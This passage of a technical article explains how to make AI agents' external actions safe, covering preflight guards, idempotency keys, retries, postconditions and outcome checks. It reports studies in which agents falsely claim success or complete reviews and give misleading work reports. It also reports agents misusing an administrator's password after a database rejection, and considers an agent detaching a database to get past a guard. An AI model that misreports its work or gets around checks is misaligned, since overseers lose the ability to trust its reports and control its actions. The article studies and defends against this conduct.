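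With 16 programs, the longer pause and mostly harmful changes, writing without any check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. In any configuration, the preflight check was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, and the separate permission service in at most 0.5%. Both methods read the facts after the agent's pause, which left a gap of less than a millisecond before the write.

The forced test shows that a preflight check offers no guarantee, but the random test shows that it still removes most of the risk if it runs immediately before the write. A company whose provider offers no conditional deletion should therefore still run a check immediately before deleting. The validator's check at 10:05 is too early to provide this benefit for a deletion at 13:02, almost three hours later.

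The random test also shows how often overly cautious guards block safe actions. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of attempts that the version guard blocked needlessly rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. At the 70% level, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the predicate guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the any-change guard, which users would probably switch off. The any-change guard blocked more than 90% of attempts even in some runs with a single competing program, because the test's own preparations could advance the global counter.

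These rates come from artificial workloads on a local database. The researchers chose the amount of traffic, the mix of changes and the length of the pause, so a company would have to measure its own rates.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The gap between checking an action and executing it is usually brief, but it can become much longer when a system is slow. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on the night of 19 October 2025, during an outage that involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend.

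One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic for each endpoint (an address that customers connect to). Three copies of another component, the Enactor, independently apply these plans. Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one after another. That night, the following happened:

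1. The first Enactor passed its check and began to apply a plan, but unusual delays forced it to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
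5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This immediately removed all the addresses for that endpoint.

Programs could no longer find DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB recovered after almost three hours, but the effects on other services lasted until the following afternoon.

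The Enactors used transactions for their updates, which prevented two Enactors from mixing their changes at one endpoint but did not stop an older plan from replacing a newer one. A transaction enforces only the conditions included in it, and each update needed the condition "only if this plan is newer than the installed one". He and Yu call this kind of protection fencing, in which the target rejects any request with an out-of-date sequence number.

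The deletion itself needed to include a check that no endpoint was using the plan. The clean-up selected plans by age, and the old plan came into use while the clean-up was running, so this check would have kept the addresses in place. The same condition protects vol-17. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans before switching it back on.

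### What happens after a block

When a guard blocks an action, the software has to decide what to do next. Lyu, Ren and colleagues distinguish four responses to a change: keep the action, refresh details that do not affect the decision, ask the agent to plan again, or block the action altogether. If the refund agent learns that the product was not defective, it should reconsider the case. If a colleague has already issued the refund, the system should block the second one.

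Their system saves time by rechecking only the conditions that a change could affect. With 4,093 recorded readings, this took 9.3 microseconds, compared with about 2.6 milliseconds for rechecking everything. These times exclude network requests. The saving is irrelevant for vol-17. The shortcut also adds a risk, because the system would skip a condition if nobody had recorded its connection to the changed fact, so the adapter should recheck the full list before a deletion.

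The agent also needs to hear about the block, and the wording affects its next step. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different notices after a guard had blocked an action that was no longer safe. They then counted how often the model tried the same action again, in 1,839 cases for each notice:

| What the notice told the model | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
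| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

A model told only that the version has changed may reasonably read the new version and try again. Retrying is often correct after a harmless change, but it was never correct in these tests. Showing Qwen3-4B the current record was enough to cut its retries from 26.9% to 1.2%. Llama-3.2-3B still retried in 86.7% of cases with the current record, and stopped retrying in most cases only when the notice said that a condition had failed. Naming the condition made a smaller difference, below the threshold of five percentage points set in advance as meaningful.

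All four models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a leading model would retry. The guard would also have stopped these retries. Clear notices are still worth the small effort because they prevent wasted work and spare approvers repeated requests.

They may also lead to workarounds, which this experiment did not measure because it counted only repeats of the blocked action. An agent that reads "not deleted: a test database is attached" could try to detach the database to make the condition true. In the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, agents that misused an administrator's password mostly did so after the database had rejected a request. The agent that asked for the deletion of vol-17 should therefore have no permission to detach services. If the developer still wants the volume deleted, the agent has to prepare a new action, and the storage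 engineer has to approve it on a screen that shows the test database.

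## When the response is lost: retrying without doing it twice

Suppose instead that nobody attaches a test database to vol-17. The checks pass, the commit adapter sends the deletion request at 13:02, and 30 seconds later it has received no response. The request may never have reached the provider, in which case the volume is intact. The provider may have deleted the volume and sent a response that the network lost. Or the provider may have stopped halfway, leaving a volume that is still listed but has no readable contents.

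Deciding whether to try again is harder for a payment than for a deletion. Suppose the company's agent has approval to pay a freelancer €500, or to pay ten freelancers in one batch, and no response arrives:

| What happened | If the adapter sends the request again | If the adapter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | The freelancer receives €500 | The freelancer receives nothing |
| Done | The freelancer receives €1,000 | The freelancer receives €500 |
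| Partly done (five of the ten payments) | Five people receive double | Five people receive nothing |
| Still under way | The freelancer receives €1,000 | The freelancer receives €500, but later |

A request that is still under way causes the most trouble, because the adapter can look for the payment, find nothing, and retry just before the original goes through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often language models duplicate an action by retrying it when no response arrives. It tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, deployments and similar work. When the action had succeeded but the response was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked for the result before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. Each task told the agent to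 do everything exactly once, and models made more duplicates when that instruction was removed.

Many client libraries retry after a timeout without reporting it to the model. In Li's tests, such retries reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. The caller has to supply the key. *Patterns of Service-oriented Architecture* (2017), from the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, explains that without one, a server that receives two purchases for the same amount can't tell whether the customer bought twice or the caller is retrying the first request.

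The payment company Stripe accepts these keys. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its programming interface stores the status code and body of the first response under the key, and keeps them for at least 24 hours. It also compares the arguments of each later request with the original ones:

| What arrives | What Stripe does |
|---|---|
| A new key | Executes the request and stores the response |
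| The same key and arguments, after the original has finished | Returns the stored response |
| The same key, while the original is still running | Returns a conflict error, so the caller should wait |
| The same key with different arguments | Returns an error |
| The same key after Stripe has removed it | Executes the request again |

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose similar rules for web services in general. A server should return error 409 if the original request is still running and 422 if the arguments have changed. Their proposal is an Internet-Draft that expired in April 2026.

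An idempotency key can prevent a second payment without revealing whether the first one happened. Version 1 of Stripe's API stores even server errors, so a retry after a 500 error returns the same error even if the payment went through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises callers to treat the outcome of a 500 as unknown and check whether the payment exists. On a retry, version 2 tries to complete the failed work, and it recognises keys for 30 days.

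Other services follow different rules. For requests to start virtual machines, AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* says that a key works within one region, so sending the same request with the same key to another region starts more machines there. If a request reuses a key with different arguments, the service may return an error or return success without doing anything.

The server also has to save the key and the effect in the same transaction. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that records decisions about agents' tool calls. In one test run, the system saved a record just before its database crashed, and the caller received an error. A retry could have created a second record, because the system marks the key as completed in a separate transaction and releases it after any error. The design in *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) avoids this by inserting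 the key in the same transaction as the effect. A simultaneous duplicate waits for the original request to finish. It receives the original's receipt if the original commits, and can execute if the original aborts.

In Li's experiment, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one at first. When all eleven did, agents attached keys in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

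### Two ways to make the key

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the content of the action and the time:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time bucket})$$

The payload contains the arguments. A time bucket is a fixed interval, such as ten minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive the key from the digest of the approval record.

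If the key depends on a ten-minute time bucket, a retry can cause a second payment. Suppose the adapter requests the freelancer's €500 payment at 13:09:50. The provider makes the payment, but the adapter crashes before the response arrives. At 13:10:20 the restarted adapter calculates the key again. This time is in the next bucket, so the key is different and the provider pays another €500. If the first request is equally likely to fall at any point in a bucket, a retry 30 seconds later falls in the next bucket 5% of the time.

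The algorithm by Mansoor and colleagues avoids this within a single run because it receives the key once and uses it for every attempt. The risk arises when software recalculates the key, for example after a restart or when the agent makes a new tool call.

Longer buckets make double payments rarer, but they can merge two genuine payments. Suppose the company owes the freelancer €500 for each of two days' work, and the agent sends two payments with identical details at 13:02 and 13:06. Both have the same key, so the provider treats the second as a repeat and returns the first payment's success message without paying again. Stripe marks such responses with the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true", which the adapter can check. Adding the invoice number to the payload would prevent the collision. A programming library described in AWS's *Idempotency* also builds its default key from the function's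 name and the request's contents, but lets developers choose particular fields instead.

A key derived from the approval record handles both cases. The record doesn't change when the adapter restarts, so the retry at 13:10:20 has the same key. Each of the freelancer's two payments has its own approval with its own nonce, so their keys differ.

This method fails if someone approves the same payment twice. After a timeout, the agent may report a failure and request a new approval. The new approval record produces a new key, and the provider pays again. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead ties the key to the task and request, so a new permission for the same request can't commit once the key has been used. An approval that covers several actions, such as deleting up to five volumes, needs a separate number for each action, or all five deletions would share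 one key.

Whichever method a company chooses, ordinary code, rather than the agent, should attach the key. In Li's tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was under way caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate, as did both retries for which the agent invented a new key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that the way a prompt labels an invalid key can mislead a model. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also listed an invalid key as an "alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

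### Checking before a retry

If a service doesn't accept keys, the adapter can look for the effect before sending the request again. Mansoor and colleagues published an algorithm for this in August 2026 that also uses a key where possible. It takes an action, its key, a limit *N* on the number of passes, and a verifier, which is a read-only check for the intended result. For the freelancer's payment, it works as follows:

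1. Send the payment with its key.
2. Start a pass and read the response. If it is a clean success, return "success".
3. If it is a definite failure, return "failure".
4. If it is ambiguous, such as a timeout, wait, then run the verifier.
5. If the verifier returns "true", the payment exists with the right details. Return "success".
6. If it returns "unknown", the evidence is inconclusive. Start the next pass without sending anything.
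7. If it returns "false", the payment isn't there. Send it again with the same key and start the next pass.
8. After *N* passes, return "failure".

The verifier has to check the whole result. In one of the paper's tasks, an invoice row could exist without all its fields, so checking only that the row exists would accept a half-finished update.

Step 2 accepts a clean success without running the verifier, so a false success message goes undetected. The ending also has two faults. If the last check returns "unknown", the algorithm returns "failure" even though the payment may have gone through, and the caller may then start a new payment with a new key. If the last check returns "false", the algorithm sends the payment again and returns "failure" without reading the response. With *N* = 1, the limit in the paper's experiment, the published version would report every retry as a failure. A safer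 version would read the last response and return "unknown" whenever it couldn't establish the outcome.

#### The 300 simulated runs

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent exactly one welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed readings, partial updates and conflicts at three levels. At the highest, the chance of a timeout was 35%. Each method had 25 runs per task and level, which makes 300 in total:

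| Task and fault level | Success without the method | Success with it | Runs with duplicates without the method | Runs with duplicates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

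The method clearly reduced duplicates, but the groups were small. The reduction was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in four of the six settings, although the paper's summary says it was significant in all six. "Success" describes the final state of the simulated system, not whether the algorithm reported the right result. A run with duplicates could also count as a success, as a fifth of the runs at the highest level did. These duplicates could not have occurred if the simulated services had enforced the keys and every attempt had used the same key.

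The comparison also favours the method, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li tested a similar check on agents that were free to investigate. The check barely changed the results for three stronger models and raised the share of correct runs from 59% to 62% for a weaker one.

In a separate test by Mansoor and colleagues, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and made duplicates in 20%. The full method succeeded in about 72% and made duplicates in 28%. The difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to doubt that automatic retries are always worth the risk.

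#### When "false" is wrong

A verifier can correctly find no payment while the original request is still under way. Li proves that no method based only on checking can solve this problem for a service without keys, unless the service limits how long a request can take. If the original request never arrived, the only way to complete the task is to send it again. A method that resends after some time *T* will also resend when the original is merely slower than *T*, because the evidence is the same in both cases.

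If the service does guarantee a limit Δ, and new payments take up to λ to appear in its list, the adapter can check safely after:

$$t_{\text{check}} = t_{\text{sent}} + \Delta + \lambda$$

With a limit of 90 seconds and a lag of two minutes, a payment sent at 13:09:50 requires a wait until 13:13:20. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes plus any lag produced correct results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour produced correct results in only 84%. Using keys on every write produced correct results in 92% without such a wait.

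### What to save before sending

The adapter can also crash after sending a request but before saving the response. When it restarts, it needs a record that it may already have acted. In the system described by Tong and colleagues, a trusted service therefore saves the attempt as "submitted", along with the exact request, before sending anything to a provider that relies on keys.

For vol-17, the adapter would save the prepared action, the approval and its used nonce, the exact request, the key if the provider accepts one, and the time of sending. It must wait for confirmation that this record is in permanent storage before it contacts the provider. After a restart, the record determines what happens next:

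| What the adapter finds | What it can conclude | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No "submitted" record | It never sent the request | Repeats the checks, then saves the record and sends |
| "Submitted", but no result | The outcome is unknown | Looks for the effect, or retries with the same key while the service still keeps it |
| A saved result | It received a response | Moves on to verification without sending again |

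A retry is part of the recorded attempt, so it doesn't need a new approval. The adapter should still repeat its commit guards before resending the request, because the original may never have arrived and someone may have attached a database to vol-17 since then.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* shows how easy it is to choose the wrong setting. Its tool for long-running programs saves a start marker before each step, but by default it runs the step without waiting for the marker to reach storage, and runs it again after a crash. A stricter setting waits for confirmation and reports an interrupted step as an error, but developers must also switch off retries to prevent a second attempt. AWS's page says in one place that this combination makes a step run exactly once, but the combination guarantees only "at most once". If the program crashes after saving the marker and before sending a payment,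 the payment remains unsent until someone investigates.

The program must also save a random key before using it. If it generates the key outside a saved step, a restart produces a different key and the service can't recognise the repeated request.

### When to stop and call a person

Liu and colleagues, in the *RetryBench* study, give a rule for deciding whether a retry is justified:

$$\text{retry} \iff \text{Protected} \;\lor\; \forall w \in W:\ \text{Ended}(w) \land \text{NoEffect}(w)$$

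"Protected" means that the service guarantees to recognise a repeated request by its key. *W* contains every situation consistent with the evidence and the service's guarantees. Without a valid key, a retry is safe only if the original request ended without effect in every situation in *W*. A list that doesn't show the payment is not enough to establish this if the list may be out of date or the request may still be running.

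If neither condition holds, the adapter should stop. Stripe sets the deadline at 24 hours after the original request. If the outcome is still unknown by then, the caller should not retry with either the old key or a new one. It should look up the payment and the request's history, and contact Stripe's support if these don't show the outcome.

Giving an agent no way to check an action's result can be safer than giving it an unreliable one. In Li's tests, strong models duplicated about 30% of the affected actions when they could check the result, but only 13% when the service offered no way to check, because they then usually asked a simulated operator for help. That operator could see what had really happened, which a person at the company often can't. Agents also can't be relied on to report duplicates afterwards, since they reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had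 made one.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, list what a person needs in order to take over. For vol-17, the handover could look like this:

| Information | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Delete vol-17 and keep its snapshots. Sent once, at 13:02, under the storage engineer's approval. |
| Known effects | None. The provider still listed the volume at 13:10. |
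| What may have happened | The request never arrived, stopped halfway or is still under way. |
| Remaining work | Delete the volume, then confirm that the snapshot exists. |
| Permitted next steps | Read the provider's log or contact its support. Send the same deletion again only after fresh checks. |
| Resources used | One deletion request and two lookups. |

The engineer should also keep everyone from using vol-17 until the outcome is known. The company may be unable to cancel a request that the provider has already accepted, so a deletion sent at 13:02 could still destroy a database that someone attaches at 13:15. As a similar precaution, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review if an action may have succeeded without a matching entry in the ledger.

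## Checking the outside world instead of the success response

Suppose the response does arrive. The commit adapter sends the deletion of vol-17 at 13:02, and one second later the provider returns "accepted". At 13:03, the provider still lists vol-17, with the status "deleting". The call has succeeded, but the volume still exists and nobody knows yet whether its snapshot will survive.

A success response can have any of these meanings:

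| Meaning | What the adapter can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The request reached the provider in a readable form | The provider may refuse it later |
| Queued | The provider has scheduled the deletion | The deletion may stall or fail |
| Applied | The provider has made the requested change | Something else may have changed too |
| Applied in part | Some of the change exists | The rest may never follow, and the response may not mention it |

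HTTP has a status code, 202, for requests that a server has accepted but not completed. But Mansoor and colleagues note that a service may return 200, the general success code, after applying only some of the intended effects. The adapter should therefore treat the result as unconfirmed until an observer has read the outside system.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Confusing a command with its result contributed to the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, while the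 control room instruments indicated that it was closed.

The valve's indicator light followed the electrical signal that operated the valve, so it changed when the signal to close went out, whether or not the valve had moved. Cooling water escaped through the open valve as steam. The operators didn't know they were losing water and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

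The operators also had no instrument that measured the water level around the core. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank, and assumed that a high level there meant water covered the core. That night the pressurizer level was high, but water did not cover the core. An indirect measurement can be accurate for years and then mislead people in the situation where they need it.

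After the accident, the NRC required operators to display the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. Substations also report a breaker's position separately from the acknowledgement of the command. For vol-17, "accepted" is like the indicator light, and checking the provider's volumes and snapshots again is like reading a position sensor.

### Writing a postcondition

A postcondition is a fact about the world that must hold afterwards if the action did what was intended. Checking that an object exists is rarely enough. For the customer-activation task in their retry experiment, Mansoor and colleagues check two values in the state *S′* after the action:

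$$C(S') = [\text{status} = \text{active}] \land [\text{activation time} \neq \text{null}]$$

A half-finished record would fail this test. But the formula doesn't count welcome messages, so it would still hold if the customer received two.

The prepared action for vol-17 already lists what should disappear and what should remain, so the postcondition can follow that list:

$$\text{Post} = \text{Gone} \land \text{SnapshotUsable} \land \text{OthersUnchanged}$$

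| Clause | What the observer checks | A weaker check that could pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | A lookup of vol-17 in the staging account returns "not found", and the same lookup finds vol-18 | vol-17 is missing from a list |
| SnapshotUsable | The 02:00 snapshot comes from vol-17, has the right size and has the status "available" | A snapshot with the right name exists |
| OthersUnchanged | Apart from vol-17, the volumes, snapshots and attachments match the inventory saved just before the deletion | The number of volumes has fallen by one |

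The last of the weaker checks would also pass if the provider had deleted vol-18 instead.

Confirming that something is absent is harder than confirming that it exists, because an empty result has many possible causes. The observer may have queried the wrong account, lacked permission to see the volume, or received only the first page of a long list. A simple control is to look up vol-18, which should exist, in the same way. If the observer can't find vol-18, its failure to find vol-17 isn't evidence that vol-17 is gone.

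The clause about other resources can fail because of someone else's work. If an engineer deletes an old test volume at 13:04, the inventory no longer matches, even though the adapter did nothing wrong. The observer then needs the provider's audit log to find out which credential was used. If the log doesn't show whether the adapter made the change, the observer should report "unknown".

#### An independent reading

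The observer should query the provider with its own read-only credential. If the adapter is configured with the wrong account, a read through the adapter would query that same account and find no vol-17 there. The adapter's cache and the agent's summary may also repeat the original error.

The observer can rarely be completely independent of the adapter, because both depend on the provider's records. Those records can be misleading. For example, Railway's interface made the PocketOS backups look unavailable although further copies existed. Restoring the snapshot to a new volume tests more than reading its status, but it takes longer and costs money.

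Checking the outside world also takes a request, which can return success and still give a wrong answer. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content doesn't answer the request. Its system, SilentGuard, looks for contradictions, for example by comparing the number of results for a filter with the number after dropping the filter's last condition. A narrower filter can't correctly return more results than a broader one, so if the provider lists 60 volumes in staging and 45 in the whole account, the observer should trust neither list.

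Before a request runs, another check rejects it if it contains a parameter the service doesn't publish. This would catch a misspelt "environment" filter that the provider would otherwise ignore. When one of these exact checks fails, SilentGuard withholds the doubtful values from the agent and names another tool that could repeat the step.

#### Delayed visibility

Many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. A reading taken right after a change may come from a copy that has not been updated yet, which Mansoor and colleagues call delayed visibility.

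An outdated reading shows the world as it was before the action, so it can raise a false alarm by listing vol-17 after the provider has deleted it. It can also hide the loss of something that was supposed to remain. If the deletion also removed the 02:00 snapshot, an outdated list would still contain it. The observer should therefore check the snapshot again after vol-17 has disappeared from the list and the longest expected delay has passed.

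The check also needs a deadline, or a stalled deletion could stay open forever. Suppose the provider's lists lag by up to two minutes and its deletions normally finish within 20. The company could set the deadline at 13:32, half an hour after the request:

| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| 13:03: vol-17 is "deleting" and the snapshot is present | Pending |
| 13:09: vol-17 is gone and the snapshot is present | Pending, because the snapshot reading may be out of date |
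| 13:11: the same, with everything else unchanged | Confirmed |
| Any time: the snapshot is missing | Mismatch |
| Any time after "deleting": vol-17 is "available" again | Mismatch, because the deletion has failed |
| 13:32: vol-17 is still "deleting", or the provider doesn't answer | Unknown |

The company should base the deadline on its own records of past deletions. A deadline that is too short produces needless "unknown" results, and engineers who see many of those will start to ignore them.

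### Comparing approved changes with actual ones

An observer can overlook changes in places that nobody thought to check. EffectMatch, a system that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, addresses this by requiring the application to list every change it accepts. Any other change within the area that the system monitors counts as a mismatch.

The system compares *A*, the approved changes, with *E*, the changes it observed:

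$$\text{Outcome}(A,E) = \begin{cases} \text{EXACT} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{DIVERGED} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{INDETERMINATE} & \text{if nobody can establish that } E \text{ is complete} \end{cases}$$

In the invoice 4711 example, *A* contains a single change, from "pending" to "paid". EffectMatch runs the agent's command inside a private database transaction and keeps that transaction open. Every monitored table has a trigger that records writes, whether they come from the command or from another trigger. Databases can postpone some rules until the end of a transaction, so EffectMatch forces these to run before the comparison. Otherwise, a postponed rule could add a change afterward.

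The record shows both the invoice update and the trigger's unapproved notification. The outcome is DIVERGED, and EffectMatch rolls back both writes. The invoice stays pending and the notification table stays empty, even though the command returned success inside the transaction.

This works only if the record is complete. EffectMatch therefore lists the routes through which a command could write or send anything before running it. Each route must be monitored or blocked, and a single unclassified route stops the operation. The system repeats this check just before the commit, in case someone has granted new permissions.

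#### Results on public tasks

The researchers replayed tool calls from a public set of shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. For 12 tasks, they worked out the approved result in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. They then introduced faults by leaving out a write, duplicating one, altering a value or changing an extra field. This produced a wrong final state in 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions. It also accepted the 27 runs in which a duplicated write made no difference to the result.

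A larger comparison covered 206 tasks, again with three runs per condition. One alternative saved every result, and another discarded the result if any tool returned an error:

| | Save everything | Discard on error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved, of 618 runs without faults | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong results saved, of 618 runs with an omitted write | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved, of 618 runs with a duplicated write | 138 | 138 | 0 |

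Discarding any run with an error caught none of the harmful duplicates, because they produced no errors. It also lost 21 correct results from runs that had recovered from an error.

EffectMatch got its zeros on the 206 tasks with the right answer supplied in advance, because *A* came from a saved correct run. The comparison shows that ordinary success and error messages are a poor guide to the final state, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to write *A* for a new task, which would be most of the work in practice. The 12 tasks with independently written approvals are better evidence on that point, but they are few.

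In another test, the researchers built 38 pairs of actions. The two actions in each pair looked identical before execution, but one had a hidden extra effect. An approver that sees only the request has to treat both alike, so if it allows the harmless action, it also allows the harmful one. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 8 of the 38 pairs and withheld the other 30. Comparing the effects after execution distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs. A better approver could not have told them apart beforehand, because the necessary information did not exist until the action ran.

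Checking only whether the agent achieved its goal can also miss actions the user did not request. In four scenarios from another benchmark, ToolSandbox, the researchers added a reminder that the user had not requested. All 12 runs still passed ToolSandbox's own goal checks, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

The comparison added about one millisecond to a typical task, not counting the time for model calls or remote services. For an operation in PostgreSQL, checking the possible routes added another 15 milliseconds.

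#### Effects that have left the boundary

EffectMatch can undo a mismatch only while it controls the changes. Many outside services have no equivalent of an open transaction. For these, EffectMatch restricts the request beforehand, then reads and classifies the result, but it cannot undo an effect that has already happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested this weaker form on GitHub, where the system changed an issue and then read back five fields, including its title and labels. It detected a changed title in all 40 runs and blocked the steps that depended on the issue. It could not determine whether its own request or somebody else had changed the title, and the wrong title remained.

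The provider won't keep the deletion of vol-17 pending while the observer checks for side effects, so if the snapshot disappears too, the observer can detect the loss but can't undo it.

### Agents' own reports

Many users see only the agent's closing message, not the state of the outside system. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied how often such messages are wrong. In a false success, the agent claims a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not. For example, an airline agent may announce a $686 refund that isn't in the database.

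The study used 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark compares each run's final state with the correct one, and by that test 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of them (36% of failures and 6% of all runs), the agent's last message claimed success. The rate among failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that the action must have worked, rather than check. An automatic search for typical phrases identified the success claims, and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels.

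False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. The difference fits the idea that an independent check discourages false claims, or at least exposes them before the conversation ends. But the telecom figure comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, so Advani doesn't treat the difference as proof of a cause.

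These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the exact rates are already out of date. The results from the study's second part are even more dated, because it used coding agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and similar models. Among failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, 76% of the verdicts were "success".

#### Newer agents

Newer models still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and report what their review covered. The sets included a backlog of software tasks, a billing service and a collection of mathematical proofs. The models, which included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, ran mostly in their makers' own command-line programs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take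 in at once.

The researchers used the logs to determine which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 409 of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Together, these two groups make up 80% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent made the false claim or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6.

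Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But when these reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, which they made demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and which they refined mainly against Claude Opus. We can therefore infer little from the rates about short, simple tasks, but they are directly relevant to one check for vol-17. If an agent has to search every configuration file and template for a reference to the volume, its statement that it found none is weak evidence without a log of the files it opened.

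#### Reports from real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues examined conversations between developers and coding agents in real projects. They took one report from each randomly selected session and compared its claims with the record of the agent's work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. This figure covers all reports, so it is not comparable with the 80% for incomplete reviews.

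The researchers also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had accomplished. Resolving a disputed report took 4.3 more user messages on average, and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Many of the agents had real evidence, but it was about the wrong thing. One pushed a repair and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for an older version, which was still running, and the new build had not started. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and wrote "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one the developer had asked about. A third reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to one line, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files but not whether it had found errors.

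A postcondition prevents such mistakes if it names the exact object and version. In the first case, the check "the service is healthy" would have passed, while "the service is running the new version and is healthy" would have failed.

#### Models that check other models

A company could ask a second language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent finished its task. In Advani's experiments, five models used as judges did little better than guessing. The probability that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of completion.

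A simple statistical classifier trained on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when the researchers trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier can help a company choose which conversations to inspect, but it can't confirm an individual deletion.

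The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and newer models do better at a related task. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the agent's earlier actions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%.

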